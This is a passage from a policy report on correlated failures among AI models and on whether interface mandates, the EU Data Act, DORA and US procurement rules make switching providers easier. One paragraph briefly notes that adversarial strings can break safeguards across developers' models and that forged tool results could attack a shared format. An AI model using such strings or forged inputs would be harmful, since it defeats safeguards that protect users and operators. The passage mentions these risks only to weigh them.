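They also simulated a job market in which each firm used an AI model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the gap may overstate the harm.

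Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher figures for forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Correlations between people's errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

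These correlations are less alarming than they look, because the same outcome goes into both errors. Suppose two people independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happen. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both sets of errors, while each person's guesses add only 0.083, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. The models forecast much better than random guessers, so this is an unfair baseline for them, but it shows that a figure near 0.77 can arise without any shared way of thinking. The range for people also comes from earlier research on different questions.

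A better reason to worry is that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their answers would not remove this shared bias. Newer models forecast far better, so the size of the bias has probably changed.

### Are the models alike, or are some questions just hard?

Two models could fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, as students who have never met fail the same hard exam questions. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's cases are hard, each model gets half of these wrong independently of the other, and neither errs on the rest. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all cases and both are wrong on 5%, close to the 5.5% expected if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

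Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Monoculture usually means that many users depend on systems that behave alike. Jo and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability, then measured the agreement that these did not explain. Most of the apparent overlap shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

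This is a strong objection to headline figures like the 60%, but the correction can also remove too much. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably have a lot in common, the leftover agreement fell to noise because the method treated any question those models all got wrong as hard. The agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared when other developers' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend reporting results under several baselines, since an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing just one.

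Some overlap remains on the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects could explain. The clusters followed developer and model family. On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the data lacked the contrast needed to detect their similarity. This leaves buyers uncertain about the leading commercial models, which are mostly on Helm.

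A hospital can know its risk without knowing why the two models fail together. In the example with hard cases, both models fail on 5% of patients whatever the reason. But the reason affects what the hospital should do. If some cases are hard for every model, a different backup will not help, and the hospital should send those cases to a doctor. If the models fail together because they come from similar sources, a backup with a different origin could catch more of the errors.

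Shared training data is one likely reason two models would fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out the theory for simple yes-or-no classifiers. To put their construction in practical terms, suppose one patient in 10,000 has an unusual form of a disease, and developers train several models on the same 20,000 records. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) that the records include no such patient, in which case all the models may miss the disease. Training more models on the same records would not help. If two models were trained on separate sets of 20,000 records, the chance that neither set included such a patient would be 1.8%. Cohen and colleagues also show that some errors come from chance in the training process, and that retraining on the same data can reduce those errors.

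Frontier developers train on far more data than this and their datasets differ, so the theory applies to them only loosely. But they all draw heavily on the public internet, and a rare condition that few people have written about will be rare in every dataset.

### Choosing a backup that fails differently

If a different brand is a poor guide to independence, buyers need a better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a measure that needs only the models' answers. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers using a compression program like the one that makes zip files. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share a lot of structure. The researchers then subtracted the similarity that the answers' length and choice of characters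 alone would predict.

Model pairs that scored as more different gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested, which were unrelated to the prompts. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it weakened to about −0.1 when stronger tools were used to control for similarity of meaning. Differences in the meaning of the answers alone barely predicted shared errors. Two models can therefore seem to have quite different opinions and still make the same mistakes.

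Tieman and Markou also put the models into groups of five that answered by majority vote. The most diverse groups by their measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and slightly more right answers. Avoiding one error in ten is worth some testing, but most errors remain. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because even 20 providers offer little diversity. They tested only questions with fixed answers, and agents that take many steps might behave differently.

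A hospital with its own test cases can measure this more directly by running both models on them and counting the cases that both get wrong. It will usually have to do this testing anyway to approve the backup. It can also use the count to judge how useful the second model would be as a check on the first.

### Would a common interface raise or lower the risk?

An interface mandate would not change what developers train their models on, so it would have little direct effect on how much the models' errors overlap. It could affect shared failures indirectly, through the equipment and habits that develop around the interface.

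Gateways are the clearest danger. If a hospital reaches two fully independent providers through one gateway that is down 0.1% of the time, the gateway leaves it without a model for nearly nine hours a year, on top of less than an hour from both providers being down at once. This is about as bad as the providers sharing a tenth of their outages. A gateway can also fail silently, as Infineon's did, and *FailureAtlas* judges silent failures to be the most dangerous kind in these systems. A mandate could reduce this risk, since customers would have less need for a gateway if every developer accepted the same format directly. Customers who kept using gateways anyway, perhaps for billing, would still have a single point of failure.

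Shared prompts are a subtler cause of joint failure. If one prompt works with every model, customers have less reason to write separate ones. If a clinic's prompt gives the wrong threshold for a dangerous fever, every model that follows instructions well will apply it. Better models don't help, because they follow the wrong instruction more reliably. Clinics already run this risk with one model, but a clinic that pays for a second might wrongly believe it has removed the risk.

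A standard could also help attacks spread, though probably not by much. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that strings of text designed to break the safeguards of open-weight models also worked on some closed ones. These strings are part of a message's content, so they can work across developers whatever the format. A standard would matter more for attacks on the format itself, such as forged tool results, or on a code library that every developer had adopted. One flaw in such a library would expose all of them at once. But many more people would examine that library, and a single repair would fix it everywhere.

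A common interface helps mainly by making it cheaper to use two models all the time. A hospital could send a tenth of its ordinary requests to the backup to check that it still works and that the hospital's account has enough capacity. This is much safer than discovering a problem during an outage. The hospital could also pay for a second opinion on its riskiest cases.

Easy switching creates a problem when many customers switch at once. If thousands of hospitals use the largest provider and have the same rival as their automatic backup, an outage at the largest provider will cause a surge in demand at that rival. Developers could limit this by selling reserved capacity, and customers could choose different backups.

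Easier switching might also lead everyone to the same best model. Kim and colleagues' job-market simulation gives some idea of how much this would matter. Far more applicants were shut out of every firm when all the firms used one model than when each used a different one. Whether the firms used a random mix or the latest model from each company made only a small difference. A mandate that moved a market from one dominant model to three or four good ones would therefore reduce shared errors, even though good models tend to err alike, but a mandate that let a whole industry converge on a single leader would increase them. The outcome depends more on how close the leading models are in quality and price than on the interface.

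## What have interface mandates achieved in other industries?

Governments have ordered telephone companies, banks and weapons makers to adopt interfaces that make suppliers easier to replace. The US rule on toll-free telephone numbers lowered prices. British open banking has led to popular new services but has had no obvious effect on how often people change banks. The US rule on modular weapons may save money, but nobody has worked out how much.

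### Moving a telephone number

In the 1980s, an American business that switched carriers for its toll-free 800 number also had to change the number. This was expensive for a mail-order company that had printed the number in every catalogue and advertisement.

The problem began with the break-up of AT&T in 1984, after which rival long-distance carriers could sell toll-free service. AT&T kept the patent rights to the database technology that local phone companies needed to find each number's carrier. In 1986 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, adopted a cruder method. Local companies routed each call by the three digits after 800, and each carrier had its own three-digit codes. A customer that left AT&T for its rival MCI had to take a new number with one of MCI's codes.

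In August 1991 the FCC decided to make toll-free 800 numbers portable, and from 1 May 1993 local phone companies could route any 800 number to any carrier. Viard estimates in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* that this portability lowered toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer.

Economists could not have been sure in advance that portability would lower prices. FCC rules stopped carriers from charging new and existing customers different prices, so each carrier had to weigh raising its price to profit from customers who found it hard to leave against lowering it to attract new customers who would find it hard to leave later. Portability weakens both motives. In a fast-growing market, weakening the motive to attract new customers could matter more, so prices could rise. Toll-free minutes grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999, yet prices fell.

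Viard studied 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free service, while others covered only ordinary long-distance calls, which customers could always move to another carrier, and served as a control group. Across all the contracts, portability lowered call prices by 4.4%. Toll-free service made up only about 31% of the average contract, which implies a fall of about 14% for toll-free calls alone (4.4 ÷ 0.31). Prices for toll-free service bought separately fell by a similar amount at both AT&T and MCI. Prices in the control group did not change significantly.

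Some of the benefit of toll-free number portability came before it took effect. Prices on contracts that included toll-free service fell by 7.8% in total, with 3.4 percentage points of the drop coming between the FCC's decision and the start of portability. Customers who signed during those months knew they would soon be able to switch carriers without losing their numbers, so AT&T had less power over them. AT&T also cut its margin on the largest contract by 12% more than on the smallest, probably because large customers had been the most locked in.

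Viard found no comprehensive data on how many customers switched. AT&T's share of the toll-free market fell from 80% in early 1990 to 67% in late 1994, but portability began more than three years into that period, so the decline is weak evidence of its effect.

The evidence from mobile number portability is more mixed. Minjung Park (2011) found that after American mobile customers gained the right to keep their numbers when switching carriers in 2003, prices fell by about 1% on the smallest plans and 7% on the largest. Sean Lyons (2006) compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching where the transfer took five days or less, but had no clear effect where it took longer. Shi and colleagues (2006) found that carriers responded to portability with discriminatory pricing, such as cheaper calls within their own network. This favours the carriers with the most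 customers, so a rule that makes switching easier can still help the biggest company.

AT&T's rights to the database technology delayed portability. The technology was ready in 1987, so by Viard's estimate customers waited six years longer than necessary for lower prices. Local phone companies scheduled installation of the new signalling system to suit their own investment plans. They did not compete with AT&T or MCI for this business, so they had little reason to obstruct customers who wanted to switch carriers.

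Customers who switched still had to negotiate a new contract, run two systems in parallel during the change and build a relationship with the new carrier. The FCC addressed another obstacle, long contracts, with a "fresh look" rule that let large customers cancel certain AT&T contracts still running when portability arrived. AT&T renegotiated many of these contracts in advance.

### Open banking in the United Kingdom

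In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the older, larger banks did not have to work hard enough to keep their customers. Few people shopped around or switched, and the market shares of the four largest banks had barely moved. The CMA wanted customers to be able to let an app read their transaction history and recommend the account that suited them best.

The CMA's order of February 2017 required nine of the largest banks, including Barclays, HSBC and Lloyds, to offer a standard interface that authorised companies could use, with a customer's consent, to read the customer's account data and make payments. The banks had to create and pay for a separate company, now called Open Banking Limited, to write the standard. An independent trustee ran the company and had the final say on technical questions, subject to the CMA's approval. The banks could argue their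 case in a steering group but had no vote.

The CMA expected the company to cost no more than £20 million and to finish its work by January 2018. Baker (2022), in *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review*, reports that the company had cost more than £150 million and that its work was still unfinished after five years. According to Open Banking Limited, the CMA confirmed in September 2024 that the work was complete, more than six and a half years after the expected date.

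Kirstin Baker, a non-executive director of the CMA, traces much of the trouble to the original timetable. The CMA set a deadline that some of those involved thought was unrealistic, in order to match a European payments law. The trustee's plan was revised three times as the CMA added requirements, circumstances changed and some banks asked for more time. Because the CMA expected the company to exist for only about two years, it paid little attention to how the company would govern itself. The trustee both chaired the company and monitored whether the banks were obeying the order. For most of one trustee's tenure, the company's board had only two members, and a separate investigation in 2021 found that the company had not been properly managed.

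It is less clear how much the banks contributed to the delay. Baker looked for lessons for the CMA and made no findings about anyone else. The banks had an interest in delay because the remedy was meant to help customers leave them, but the extra requirements and poor planning could explain much of the delay.

Baker thinks the CMA was right to leave the technical details out of the order. Nobody could have specified them in 2017, and a detailed order would have needed an amendment whenever the technology changed. But the lack of detail led the banks, the company and other interested parties to disagree about what the order covered.

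The UK's open banking interface is now widely used and works well. Open banking had about 5 million users in 2022. By November 2025 the figure was 16.56 million (Open Banking Limited, 2026), but this counts connections between customers and brands, so someone who uses three apps may be counted three times, as Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025* explains. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls*, reports 40.16 million payments in June 2026 and 99.8% availability, or about an hour and a half of downtime a month. The number of payments rose by 53% in a year, and *Open banking*, a summary from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, attributes much of the growth to a new kind of flexible recurring payment.

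These figures are weak evidence of whether open banking achieved the CMA's original aim. Most of the growth has been in services that people use alongside their existing bank, such as payments and budgeting tools. Since 2013, a separate service has moved British customers' incoming and outgoing payments to a new current account within seven working days. It has handled roughly a million switches a year on average, with no obvious jump after open banking began. The numbers tend to rise when banks offer cash to new customers. The totals can't show whether there would have been fewer switches without open banking. An app that shows accounts from several banks in one place might give people less reason to move. Baker recommended that the CMA evaluate the effects of some of its complex remedies, which would be a good way to find out.

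A customer changing banks still has to open an account, pass identity checks and perhaps ask for a new overdraft. Open banking can give the new bank a full record of the customer's spending, but the bank still decides for itself whether to lend.

### Weapons with standard connectors

American law requires weapons programmes to use a "modular open system approach", which means building weapons from separate components that connect through standard interfaces. When a radar or guidance unit becomes obsolete, the military should be able to buy a replacement from any qualified company. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* applies the rule to major programmes that entered technology or system development after 1 January 2019, and Congress extended it to other programmes in 2021. All must comply "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves considerable room for exceptions.

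Interfaces should follow widely supported industry standards if suitable ones exist. If not, the contractor must deliver a machine-readable description of the data that crosses the interface and explain what each field means. Enforcement comes mainly before full development. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a major programme cannot enter that stage until a senior official confirms in writing that its interfaces are clearly defined or, if it does not use the modular approach, that the approach was impractical.

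In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined how 20 programmes applied the law. Fourteen reported using the modular approach to at least some extent, but most of those had left required information out of their planning documents, such as which components the design would make replaceable. The officials responsible for checking these documents told GAO they had limited capacity to review the modular parts and relied on their subordinates, which weakens the protection a written finding can offer.

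None of the 20 programmes had formally compared the costs and benefits of a modular design. Pentagon policy did not explicitly require a comparison, and officials knew of no agreed method for making one. They could offer only two studies of the savings: an unvalidated analysis by a consultant and a graduate programme project. Some officials also said open designs had saved money on a patrol aircraft and on submarine combat systems. GAO's argument that modular designs should reduce the cost of upgrades and repairs is plausible, since operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost, but it is not a measurement of savings.

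Programme managers mostly considered near-term costs. Managers of the B-52 bomber's radar programme dropped a plan for a modular radar, estimated to cost $40–60 million, partly because they feared delay. Test failures and other problems still delayed the programme by ten months.

Two missiles adapted from the same older design may eventually provide a better test. The Navy decided that a modular version of its missile was impractical because the programme lacked the money, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had made a business case. Air Force leaders insisted on a modular design for theirs, expecting it to cost more to develop but much less to upgrade. If both services record the cost of later upgrades, comparing them could show whether the extra spending was worthwhile, though the missiles also differ in other ways.

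More programmes now say they comply. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 13 of 19 major programmes and 16 of 23 faster ones expected to use a modular approach that fully meets GAO's recommended practices. But the Pentagon is no closer to knowing how much this saves. In June 2026 a representative said the department was not pursuing ways to estimate the costs, according to the follow-up actions for GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). By August the department had fully carried out only three of GAO's 14 recommendations.

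Groups of private companies write many of the standards, and some charge a licence fee to use them. Contractors have also influenced the rules on who owns interface data. The Pentagon began work on these rules in 2012 and was still drafting them in late 2024, partly because Congress kept changing the law. Industry groups had objected that an earlier proposal would give the government more rights than it needed, and industry and the department had agreed to a three-year freeze on several related rules. The Navy's hypersonic missile programme also told auditors that its contractors hesitated to adopt new standards.

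Buyers still have to test each new component and fit it into the weapon, and they may have to pay for the data rights. Public interface specifications could also help an enemy find weaknesses, so an open design needs extra security work.

### Would the same benefits carry over to AI models?

| | 800 numbers | Open banking | Modular weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became easier to move or replace | A telephone number | Account data and payment instructions | A component behind a connector |
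| Who wrote the standard | Local phone companies used database technology that belonged to AT&T | A company paid for by nine banks and run by a trustee | Often groups of private companies |
| Delay | Technology ready in 1987, in use from 1993 | Due in January 2018, complete in September 2024 | Data-rights rules unfinished 12 years after work began |
| Measured result | Prices fell by about 14% | 16.56 million connections, no obvious rise in account switching | 29 of 42 programmes expect to comply fully, savings unknown |
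| Costs that remained | New contracts, running two systems | Identity checks, a new lending decision | Testing, integration, data rights |

These mandates all dealt with something fixed and simple. An 800 number reaches the same business whichever carrier handles the call, and an account balance is the same in every app. The carriers' services were also much alike, because AT&T and MCI relied on the same local networks and differed mainly in billing and support. But a clinic that sends the same question to two AI models may get two different answers. A standard format for AI would therefore let customers send the same requests to another model, but they would still have to check its answers.

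Weapons are the closest match to AI models, because a new radar with the right connector can still perform differently from the old one and has to be tested. But interface mandates for weapons have produced almost no evidence on cost. The clearest evidence of lower prices comes from telephone numbers, which are the least like AI models, so the 14% fall in toll-free prices is a weak basis for predicting how a mandate would affect AI prices.

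A standard does not remove the switching costs that come from familiarity with a supplier. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) describes how users come to trust a particular model as they learn its quirks, and how technical staff specialise in one vendor's tools. It also cites the US Department of Agriculture, which paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's equivalent would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more. Google's programs can open Microsoft's files, so most of the expected switching cost presumably came from something other than the file format.

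Switching speed also seems to matter. In Lyons's comparison, mobile portability had a clear effect only where customers could move within five days. An AI customer can point its software to a new model in minutes, but may then spend weeks testing that model, as Tursio did even with a well-practised routine. If customers respond to the total time it takes to switch, a mandate that speeds up only the software change might have little effect on prices.

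AI prices would also be harder to predict because developers face no rule like the FCC's. They can offer private discounts to a large customer that threatens to leave while charging others full price. A mandate might still lower prices before it took effect, as the 1991 decision did, if customers believed it was coming. AI buyers with multi-year spending commitments would probably also benefit from a "fresh look" right to cancel, whatever the message format.

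Portability also worked well for telephone numbers because a third party routed the calls. Local phone companies sent each call to the carrier the customer had chosen and gained nothing by favouring AT&T. AI has no obvious equivalent, since requests usually go straight to the developer, which wants to keep the customer. Gateways that route requests to different developers come closest, but they add another company that can fail.

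Customers' own records, such as past conversations, uploaded documents and fine-tuning examples, suit this kind of mandate better because, like bank statements, they stay the same when they move to a new supplier. Open banking suggests that a regulator can make large companies share such records through a secure, reliable interface, if it is prepared to wait several years and spend far more than it planned. The new supplier would still have to show that it could use the records well.

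The weapons law also requires an explanation of what each field in an interface means, which goes beyond specifying the wire format. A similar rule for AI models could help by requiring developers to state whether an enforced answer format also applies to tool calls. Ambiguity on this point led to the invented sources at Infineon.

Standards for AI would have to change much more often than those for telephone numbers, because AI developers replace their message formats within a few years. Such changes can be hard to absorb. Two weapons programmes told GAO in 2026 that their greatest difficulty with modular design was adjusting to new policies and standards when they were already checking a finished design. An AI mandate would probably need something like the British arrangement, in which the law sets broad duties and a separate body maintains the details. The CMA's experience suggests that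 such a body needs proper governance from the start and a budget that does not assume it will close after two years.

A government can also require second sources without specifying an interface. According to Bright and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that defence contractors would have to maintain at least two qualified sources for critical parts of their programmes, partly to prevent lock-in. A qualified source is one that has already been tested, and most of the mandates above did not remove the cost of that testing. At the time, his department had no second AI model for its classified work.

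## What do current rules require, and what has been proposed?

The closest thing to an interface mandate that AI developers already face is the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Its chapter on switching between cloud services says that providers of "data processing services" must remove obstacles that keep customers from ending their contracts, moving their data or using several providers at once. Lawmakers had rented servers and online software in mind, so it is not obvious that a hosted AI model counts as a data processing service.

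### Is a hosted model a cloud service?

The chapter covers any provider with customers in the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore owe duties to a hospital in Lyon, but not to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. The Act defines a data processing service as one that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that they can configure and scale quickly with minimal help from the provider.

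The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold to businesses fits this definition. Customers sign up themselves, pay by the token and use as much or as little as they like, so in substance they are buying computing power. A model on a platform such as Amazon Bedrock fits even more clearly, because the underlying cloud is already a data processing service. Consumer chatbots probably fall outside the definition. The European Commission's non-binding *FAQ Data Act* (2026) distinguishes customers who use such a service from people who only use a function it makes possible, such as listening to music. Someone asking ChatGPT a question is much like the music listener.

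A developer could try the same argument about its API, since a hospital that sends a prompt gets text back and never configures a server. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition as contested, with the result depending on whether one looks at the underlying infrastructure or the service the customer receives. Gauci probably has the better argument for business APIs, because the Commission counts applications among the computing resources and treats software as a service as covered if it meets the rest of the definition. The Court of Justice could still disagree.

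Even if the Act covers hosted models, its rights belong to whoever holds the contract. A hospital often gets its model inside another company's product, such as a record system or a medical device. That company is then the developer's customer and can ask to switch to another developer, while the hospital can only leave the company.

### An open interface need not be a common one

The Act's strongest technical duty applies to companies that rent out bare infrastructure, such as servers. They must take all reasonable measures to help a departing customer reach "functional equivalence" with its new provider, meaning roughly that the new service gives a materially comparable outcome for the same input. The European Commission confirms that this duty covers only infrastructure. If it also covered hosted models, a regulator would have to decide whether GPT and Claude gave materially comparable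 outputs for the same patient's notes.

This duty would benefit a hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented servers, because the old host has to help it move the parameters and its own software to another host. But the hospital could already move fairly easily, and the duty gives less help to customers of closed models, who need it more.

Providers of platforms and software, which would include hosted models, must instead make "open interfaces" available free of charge and equally to all customers and the new provider. They must also give enough information for a programmer to write software that communicates with the service. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documentation. The Act does not require developers to share a common interface, so both could comply while one calls a field `parameters` and the other calls it `input_schema`.

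Another provision could turn this into a real interface mandate. The Commission can publish a reference to a common standard for a given type of service in a central repository, and providers of that type then have at least 12 months to make their services compatible. Getting there takes several steps:

1. The Commission maps the existing standards and open specifications.
2. It asks European standards bodies to draft a standard, or prepares a common specification from an existing open one.
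3. It adopts a legal act, which a committee of member states examines.
4. It publishes the reference, and the 12 months begin.

In January 2026 the European Commission's guidance still described the mapping of interoperability standards as a first step to come. The Commission has since published a study of these standards and describes its powers to go further, but the study is not binding. If the Commission published a reference for language models on 1 January 2027, developers would not have to comply before 2028. It might adopt a document like OpenAI's Open Responses, but the Act accepts only specifications that meet the EU's criteria for how they are developed, and OpenAI's leading role could be an obstacle.

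The standard would also have to cover more than a wire format. The Act requires specifications to address the same five aspects of interoperability as the ISO/IEC cloud standard, including behaviour, and to leave room for new functions. Nobody yet knows how to specify the behavioural part for a language model. But the Act requires only that a specification address it "adequately", so the Commission might need only a few rules on matters such as error messages and combining tools with enforced answer formats. Those rules would still be quite useful.

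### Which company has to do the work?

The Act places most of its technical duties on the provider a customer is leaving, but the silent failures that make a hurried switch dangerous tend to occur at the new provider. For example, when a clinic moves from OpenAI to Claude through Anthropic's compatibility layer, Anthropic's software ignores the reasoning setting.

Anthropic would have some duties in that case. Every party to a switch, including the new provider, must cooperate in good faith. Providers must also tell their customers about the ways of moving to their service and any technical limits they know of. Anthropic's published list of ignored settings looks like a good example of the required disclosure. But a warning in the documentation is weaker than an error message, because it helps only if an engineer reads it before an outage.

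The European Commission states explicitly that the old provider does not have to rebuild the customer's application in the new provider's environment. Under the Act, providers also need not develop new technologies or hand over trade secrets. Penda's engineers spent their time on thresholds and alert rules, and the clinic would be responsible for the equivalent work if it switched providers.

Two exemptions could matter for AI. If a provider has mostly built a service to one customer's needs and doesn't sell it broadly, the duties on functional equivalence, switching charges and common standards don't apply. A hospital that uses a custom platform built around its protocols might therefore have weaker rights than one that bought a standard API. The whole chapter also doesn't apply to versions offered for a limited time for testing and evaluation. AI developers often release models as "previews"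 and could argue that these are exempt, though the argument would be weak for a preview that customers use in production for months.

### Leaving on a schedule

A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It then has up to 30 days to complete the transition, so an ordinary switch should take about three months at most. If the provider can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months, for a total of nine including notice. The service has to continue during the switch.

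The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. This is probably the most valuable right in the chapter for a critical user, because it allows time for requalification. A hospital could keep the old model running beside the new one until its doctors had compared the two models' answers. The right may not stop a developer from retiring a model on its usual timetable, though. That depends on whether the contract promises a particular model or just access to whichever models the developer offers.

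These deadlines work only if the provider can keep serving the customer. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the American directive, and a European right to a three-month transition would not have made it lawful for Anthropic to continue. The Act restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU, but that restriction does not cover orders to stop a service.

Customers can take their "exportable data" with them, which covers their inputs, the service's outputs and the records generated by their use. For a hosted model, this should include prompts, stored answers, uploaded documents and fine-tuning examples. Gauci writes that the Act gives no access to model outputs as such, but he relies on a recital that mainly concerns data from connected devices, and the Commission's guidance expressly includes output data in the switching chapter. His argument is stronger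 for model weights, so a customer would probably have to leave a fine-tuned closed model behind.

The Act is less clear about whether providers must hand over encrypted reasoning. Providers may withhold data about the internal functioning of their service to protect trade secrets, as long as this does not impede or delay switching. A customer whose agent was halfway through a task could argue that withholding the reasoning impedes or delays switching. The developer could answer that the next model can work from the question and the tool results. Both positions seem reasonable under the Act's text.

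### Switching charges end in January 2027

Providers may currently charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, including for transferring data out of their systems. They may still charge for data transfer at cost when a customer uses two providers side by side, because that traffic can continue indefinitely.

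The ban matters a lot to a company with huge archives in the cloud but very little to most users of language models, because text files are small. Suppose a hospital has a million stored conversations of 20 kilobytes each. Moving those 20 gigabytes would cost $1.80 at nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for taking data out of a large cloud. Testing the new model would cost thousands of times more, and the hospital would still have to pay for that under the Act.

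Providers can also still charge customers for ending a fixed-term contract early. The European amendments under negotiation would expressly allow proportionate penalties for early termination, which is nearly the opposite of the FCC's "fresh look" rule for telephone contracts. Greenberg Traurig adds that the legislators have not made clear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early at all, or can only demand the transfer of its data. The answer would matter a great deal to an AI customer with a three-year spending commitment.

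### Amendments under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It describes the changes to the switching rules as targeted exemptions for smaller companies and for providers of custom-made services.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the Council's draft had by July 2026 limited both exemptions to contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. One would cover standard services that a provider had mostly adapted to a particular customer. The other would cover smaller providers of platforms and software. Infrastructure providers would get neither exemption, and the ban on switching charges would remain. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large for the second exemption, and neither exemption would cover a standard API contract signed in 2026. The draft would also give the EU's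 body of telecoms regulators a role in coordinating enforcement of the switching rules.

An opinion drafted for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) warns that broad exemptions could weaken portability rights and fragment the switching rules. The Council's narrowly drafted text answers much of this objection but leaves the definition of a data processing service as vague as before. Clarifying that definition was the most useful thing the package could have done for AI, so developers will still have to judge for themselves whether the chapter covers them.

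None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That date now looks doubtful. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a dispute inside Parliament's largest political group had paused the talks.

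### Banks must plan their own exit

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, puts the main burden on the customer. Before a bank signs a contract for a digital service that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that provider, or on closely connected ones, for other such functions. If either is true, it must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives.

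The bank also needs a documented exit plan. It must identify alternative solutions and work out how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house without disrupting its business. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

A hosted model falls within DORA much more easily than within the Data Act, because DORA covers digital and data services that a firm receives through information systems on an ongoing basis. Deciding whether the model supports a critical function is harder. A model that decides which payments to block as fraud probably does, while one that drafts marketing emails does not.

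DORA requires no particular interface. A bank could comply by keeping an older fraud system ready or by writing a separate connection to a second model. The requirement to test exit plans is more demanding, because a bank that names GPT as its replacement for Claude would have to partly requalify its system with GPT in advance. How much testing is enough depends on the supervisor, and a bank might try to count a tabletop discussion as a test.

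The attention to connected providers could also help firms spot shared points of failure. A bank that used Claude with Grok in reserve would have had reason to ask who ran the computers behind each, and might have discovered that both relied on the Memphis data centre before they failed on 3 September. DORA also lets European supervisors oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Supervisors could therefore examine some of the clouds that host Claude and GPT models before they had similar powers over the developers.

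### American rules for government buyers

American policy works mainly through government purchasing. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in its AI procurement memo M-25-22, to write protections against vendor lock-in into new AI contracts, such as data and model portability, knowledge transfer from the vendor, and clear licensing and pricing. The memo clearly covers hosted models. But each agency decides what portability means in its own contract, so one might ask for an export of its fine-tuning examples and another for a particular API. The memo excludes national security systems, so its protections did not cover the Pentagon's classified work with Claude.

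The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026. One of its most disputed terms would give agencies a licence to use a model for any lawful government purpose, much like the right the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. This licence would let an agency do more with its current supplier but would not help it prepare another one.

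Hegseth's November 2025 call for two qualified sources comes much closer to second-sourcing. If the Pentagon applied it to language models, it could comply by qualifying a second model, without requiring a common interface. The modular open systems law concerns interfaces. It might apply to a model that a contractor builds into a weapon as a replaceable component, but it would not cover a chat service for staff.

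US Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt introduced a bill in December 2024 that would make the Pentagon hold a competition for each purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude). The bill would also favour the use of several clouds. Competition at the time of purchase keeps the initial price down, but even after a fair competition, a department can end up with one supplier that it cannot easily leave.

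### Sovereignty rules for public buyers in Europe

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American directive against Fable 5, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the act aims to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers of cloud and AI computing. Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory.

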